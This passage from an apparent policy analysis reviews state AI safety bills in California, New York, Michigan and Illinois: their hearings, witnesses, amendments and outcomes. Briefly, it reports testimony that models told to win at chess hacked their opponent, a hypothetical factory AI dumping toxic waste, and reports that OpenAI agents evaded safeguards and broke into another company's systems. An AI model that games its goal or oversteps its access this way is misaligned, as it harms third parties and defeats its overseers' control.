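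The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on June 18. According to CalMatters' transcript, the lead witnesses in support were Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode, and Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, who had founded an AI startup. Revanur said that companies couldn't be trusted to regulate themselves and had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Neither witness mentioned human extinction, but Kagan warned that the next generation of models, unlike current ones, might pose a risk of attacks on the power grid and a new pandemic.

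Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, probably gave the committee its most useful answer. METR takes no position on legislation, but Wiener had brought Painter to answer technical questions. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked how long the safety tests would take, Painter said they took less than ten weeks for the models then available and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million, which would be under 10 percent of a $100 million training budget. This rough estimate gave legislators figures to weigh against the claim that the tests were infeasible.

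The first opposing witness was a scientist from a San Diego company that forecasts local weather. He acknowledged that the bill wouldn't cover his company's model, but he worried that rules that slowed the large developers would hurt everyone else, because small companies build on large models. He also said the state should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the underlying mathematics. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber objected to making developers liable for what other people did with their models, and warned that the shutdown rule could cut off harmless products built on a model.

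Ten business groups then registered their opposition, though two of them would have accepted the bill with amendments. Four people registered support, representing two of the sponsors, the Future of Life Institute, and a labor union. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said nobody had told her directly that they disagreed with the bill's definition of critical harm. Legislators mostly asked about costs, timing and liability, so a witness who spent two minutes arguing that catastrophe was possible would have addressed few of their questions.

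#### Which amendments followed the hearing

Wiener accepted a long list of committee amendments before any witness had spoken, so that day's testimony can't have caused them. The committee's staff had worked late into the night negotiating them with his office. Daylami called them the most substantial changes to date and said that CalChamber was still reading them. Some witnesses testified without having finished reading the bill.

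Later changes to the bill match the hearing more closely. Irwin doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the bill's new AI safety agency and suggested giving it fewer tasks. Wiener replied that he expected further changes to it. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) reports that in August he removed the agency and narrowed the liability provisions to punish companies only for actual harm, in response to the tech industry's concerns. Irwin's questions may have contributed to these changes, but the industry had been making similar complaints for months.

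Supporters also spoke outside the hearing room. Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing* describes a demonstration for lawmakers that included Kevin Esvelt, an MIT professor who studies biological threats. He said the risk was still small but that he wanted to close the vulnerability before AI could help someone create a pandemic. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that AI would wake up and kill everyone. The same article quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who objected that startups would have to pay lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

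The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 15 in August, CalMatters (2024) reported. But eight California Democrats in Congress had already written to Newsom that they would support a veto if the Assembly passed the bill as it then stood, according to Pluribus News. Newsom vetoed it in September.

### California's SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom set up a group of experts on the most advanced AI models. The group published its report in the first half of 2025, and Wiener used parts of it in SB 53. The new bill dropped the shutdown rule and the liability for catastrophic harm. It focused on transparency, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protected employees who reported dangers.

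Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too. Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety legislation, replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, among the bill's supporters. CalChamber and its allies had moved from opposing the bill outright to opposing it unless Wiener amended it. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0.

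Wiener kept negotiating over the summer. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that he was talking to the bill's opponents in the tech industry while trying to persuade the governor to sign. The Assembly then amended the bill so heavily that it had to go back to the privacy committee, which heard it again on September 11. The main changes were:

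- Only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million had to make detailed disclosures, while smaller developers of very large models had to publish basic safety information.
- Developers would send risk assessments of models they used only internally to the state's emergency services office in confidence, and would not have to publish them.
- The attorney general lost the power to issue regulations, and a state department would instead recommend changes to the legislature each year.
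- Each violation could bring a penalty of $1 million.

According to CalMatters, Adam Billen of Encode said at the second hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent her two minutes on a publicly owned computing cluster, a popular part of the bill that had little to do with catastrophic risk. A lobbyist for Anthropic registered support. Daylami stated CalChamber's objections very briefly and referred members to its letter. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it that month.

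The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, herself raised the possible destruction of the human race when she asked Wiener about the worst scenario. He cited weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks and the electric grid. An AI risk activist might have answered more frankly, but Dixon accepted his examples and moved on to whether criminals would obey the law.

### Why the governor signed one bill and vetoed the other

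Testimony explains very little of the difference, because both bills passed the legislature comfortably. If the sponsors had brought better witnesses in 2024, they might have won a few more Assembly votes, but Newsom could still have vetoed the bill.

The expert report probably mattered more. It gave Newsom recommendations from a group he had set up, so he could sign a bill based on them without appearing to reverse himself. Negotiation also mattered, since the governor's staff had helped settle the final text. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also noted before the September hearing that changes to the bill were meant to address opponents' concerns.

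SB 53 also required much less. A transparency bill with no liability for catastrophes might have survived in 2024 without an expert report, but nobody can test that because the report, the negotiations and the weaker requirements came at the same time. Billen and Wiener both credited the report, though they had an obvious reason to emphasize it while asking for the governor's signature.

Some of the sponsors' work on SB 1047 later contributed to SB 53. SB 53 adopted the earlier bill's 10^26 threshold for training computation, and without that bill there would have been no veto message and perhaps no expert group. A group that wanted any law at all on the largest models got one after two years of work, but a group that cared mainly about liability could reasonably see SB 53 as a defeat.

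### New York's RAISE Act and the January 2026 hearing

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it late that year. The act covers AI models that cost more than $100 million or exceed a certain amount of computing power, and aims to prevent them from causing "critical harm", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). There seems to be no published testimony on the bill, which is normal in New York.

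The New York Senate's hearing on January 15, 2026 took place after the RAISE Act had become law and dealt with a different bill, the New York AI Act. That bill is mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the hearing, published a 49-page official account in May, *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026). It lists 20 witnesses from unions, companies, universities, civil liberties groups and community organizations. None represented a group focused on catastrophic risk.

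The account is still useful to such groups because Gonzalez recorded the feedback of each witness separately. The table gives a few examples.

| Witness | Suggestion in the official account |
|---|---|
| Ben Winters, Consumer Federation of America | Put the contents of the bill's Section 88 risk reports into the notice that lets people opt out |
| Corinne Worthington, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project | Write a New York auditing standard instead of relying on NIST's framework |
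| Maren Hurley-Matz, New Economy Project | Shorten the 45 to 90 days allowed for investigating an appeal |
| Mia McDonald, Communications Workers of America | Make employers tell unions when they introduce AI tools |
| Alex Spyropoulos, Tech:NYC | Drop the audits and pay the attorney general's office to test AI systems |

Gonzalez also recorded when witnesses didn't answer. She asked Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, whether a narrower bill would be acceptable, and noted that he offered no specific proposal. A witness who opposes part of a bill should therefore bring replacement text. Gonzalez didn't say which suggestions she would adopt.

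The longest argument was about independent audits, which many AI risk groups also want. Spyropoulos and Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, said the auditing profession was too immature. Danny Manimbo, whose firm audits companies against an international standard for managing AI, replied that such audits were already happening and cost $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, said companies that didn't know how to audit their products shouldn't release them.

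Manimbo's figure would be weak evidence of what it costs to audit the most dangerous models. The standard he described covers how a company organizes its oversight of AI. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is different work, and Painter estimated that it costs many times as much. A risk group that cited Manimbo's figure would need to explain this difference before an opponent pointed it out.

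Some people at the hearing thought New York had already given catastrophic risk too much attention. *Testimony* (2026), a written submission, accepted that the state must regulate AI disasters but argued that a definition based on more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage excludes harms that marginalized and working-class New Yorkers already face. A risk group could support the narrower bill on discrimination without giving up anything, and might gain allies it would otherwise have to argue with.

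### Michigan's House Bill 4668

In Michigan, Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced a bill for companies that spend more than $100 million a year developing large models. It would apply to models that cost at least $5 million. Companies would have to test these models for dangerous capabilities and have safety plans to prevent "critical risk", meaning death or serious harm to more than 100 people or over $100 million in damage.

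Nichols reported in Michigan Advance that Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment told Michigan's House Judiciary Committee that some advanced models, when told to win at chess, had hacked their opponent instead. "Hacking to win at chess is almost funny," he said, but it would be much less so in a hospital or a factory's control system. He also said he was a native Michigander, which fits the evidence that legislators care who is speaking.

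Kroth then described an imaginary factory where an AI system, told to make the plant more efficient, decides by itself to save on waste management by dumping toxic waste in a river. The story was easy to follow, but it was weaker evidence than the chess experiments because nothing like it had happened. Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project argued that the largest companies already had safety plans, so the bill would mainly stop them from cutting corners as competition increased. He warned that time to get ahead of the danger was running out.

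Nichols names no industry witness, so it isn't clear who opposed the bill. The committee was also considering Lightner's companion bill, which would add a mandatory eight-year sentence for using AI to commit a crime. News outlets don't appear to have reported a vote on the safety bill since. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before Michigan's two-year session ends this month.

### Illinois and the first law requiring annual audits

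Illinois legislators had several competing proposals in early 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would have required safety plans and transparency reports but also shielded developers from liability for some disasters. According to PPC Land, the bill covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage, and OpenAI supported it. In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill.

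Cunningham also chaired the Senate subcommittee that held two days of hearings on AI that month. He wanted to hear testimony on the various bills and find the best way forward, according to Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented three measures of her own. In March, the Senate twice set committee deadlines for Cunningham's bill, the later one for April 24 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

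Industry groups mostly made familiar arguments to the subcommittee. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained of vague definitions and overly broad requirements. Pensyl repeated the argument against outside audits that she had made in New York three months earlier. She also said in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl* (Pensyl, 2026) that only Congress should regulate the safety of the most advanced models, because national security was involved.

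OpenAI, a BSA member, was more flexible. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Senate subcommittee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting similar rules. A group preparing for a hearing can check whether the members of a trade association differ from it in their own statements, because a legislator may want to ask about the difference.

#### SB 315

The bill that passed was SB 315, which Edly-Allen sponsored in the Senate and Daniel Didech in the House. Like SB 53, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, includes a model escaping its developer's control among the risks covered. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year.

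Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill and testified for it. As Capitol News Illinois reported, he told legislators that three leading AI companies had found in their own safety tests that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. This evidence was well chosen because the companies could not easily dismiss their own results as speculation. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support, and Anthropic's lobbyist, James Hartmann, told the Senate Executive Committee that the company backed the bill, according to another Capitol News Illinois article.

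TechNet, a technology industry group, led the objections to audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill kept the annual audits. Governing reported votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

The result was better for AI risk groups than SB 53, but factors other than their testimony helped a great deal. Illinois could copy much of its bill from two states that had already acted, and the two companies that might have done most to stop the bill supported it. Wisor's influence on the text before the hearings probably mattered more than his testimony.

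The audits are also limited. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Wisor explaining that an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. A company with a poor plan can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wants outside evaluators to assess the risks directly.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and published safety frameworks aren't due until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also prevents Illinois cities from regulating AI, so volunteers there can no longer start with a city council.

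In September 2026, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, joined Senator Scott Wiener and Didech in asking the leading AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with independent checks, until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, ties the proposal to reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into another company's systems. Their proposal was voluntary, but it was closer to what PauseAI wants than anything in the three laws. The incidents probably persuaded the legislators more than any witness had, though years of contact with safety groups may have prepared them to react as they did.

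### Volunteers, students and parents

PauseAI volunteers don't appear in the published accounts of these hearings, and none seems to have testified on a catastrophic-risk bill in any other state in 2025 or 2026. Some may have sent letters or registered a position, which reporters rarely mention. The groups that did testify mostly sent paid staff, who can visit a capitol on a weekday at short notice.

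Students came closest to being volunteer witnesses. Revanur, who started Encode as a teenager, ended her 2024 testimony by telling legislators, "My generation will thank you for it." In 2025 Billen told the privacy committee that he had recently brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento to explain why they wanted AI legislation. They visited while Wiener was still negotiating the final version of SB 53. The bill became law a few weeks later, though nobody has suggested that the students changed any votes.

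Students and parents have also testified about AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. According to a Citizen Portal summary of a hearing in Washington State, high school students and Danica Noble of the state's parent-teacher association supported safeguards for these products but asked for an exemption for classroom tools. Researchers at the hearing linked companion chatbots to delusions and suicidal thoughts. Ordinary people can speak about such harms from experience, which may be why volunteers are easier to find for these bills.

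A PauseAI chapter could still help with a catastrophic-risk bill. Any number of supporters could have given their names and positions at the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, but only four did. If a dozen local engineers had also done so, the support would have looked much less like the work of a few organizations.

### The dispute over donors

Opponents of SB 1047 often described its supporters as a network funded by a few rich donors. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying affiliate co-sponsored the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (EA). Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporting groups linked to the movement, including some funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

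Several of the main AI risk groups shared funders, and nearly everyone who spoke for California's SB 1047 in June 2024 represented an organization. The only person who clearly spoke just for himself was Chris Nicholson, a machine learning engineer who strongly opposed the bill.

The supporters testified under their own names and the committee's analysis listed the sponsors, so this wasn't astroturfing. The coalition was also broader than Tan suggested. It included the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if it were amended. By 2026 OpenAI was testifying for a safety bill, which made it harder to claim that such bills were an effective altruist project.

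Companies pay for much of the opposition. BSA's testimony in Illinois lists more than 40 member companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz invest in AI startups. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed SB 1047, reported that Y Combinator had led an open letter from over 140 startups and that Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website against the bill. If common funders make a group of nonprofits suspect, a startup letter organized by a startup investor deserves the same suspicion.

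A company that opposes a bill usually has a financial interest that legislators can easily understand and discount. A donor's motives can be harder to judge, and a foundation that supports ten groups can make one opinion look like ten. California requires organizations that lobby to report their spending, so those reports are a starting point for comparing the two sides.

Who funds each side doesn't determine whether safety tests cost a few million dollars or whether the shutdown rule would have harmed small companies. Legislators may still ask about funding, so a witness should have a plain answer ready. A volunteer can say they paid for their own bus ticket, and a witness from a funded group can say, "Two foundations provide most of our budget, and both are named on our website."

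### The bills and their results

| Bill | Risk witnesses | Changes after the hearing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Encode; METR answered questions but took no position | New agency removed and liability narrowed in August 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Encode; Secure AI Project registered support | Revenue threshold and confidential reports added between the July and September 2025 hearings | Signed in September 2025 |
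| New York RAISE Act | No published testimony found | – | Signed in late 2025 |
| New York AI Act | None among the 20 listed witnesses | Suggestions recorded in May 2026, with no decision on them | Under discussion in May 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment; Secure AI Project | None reported | No reported vote |
| Illinois SB 315 | Secure AI Project | Annual audits kept despite TechNet's objection | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
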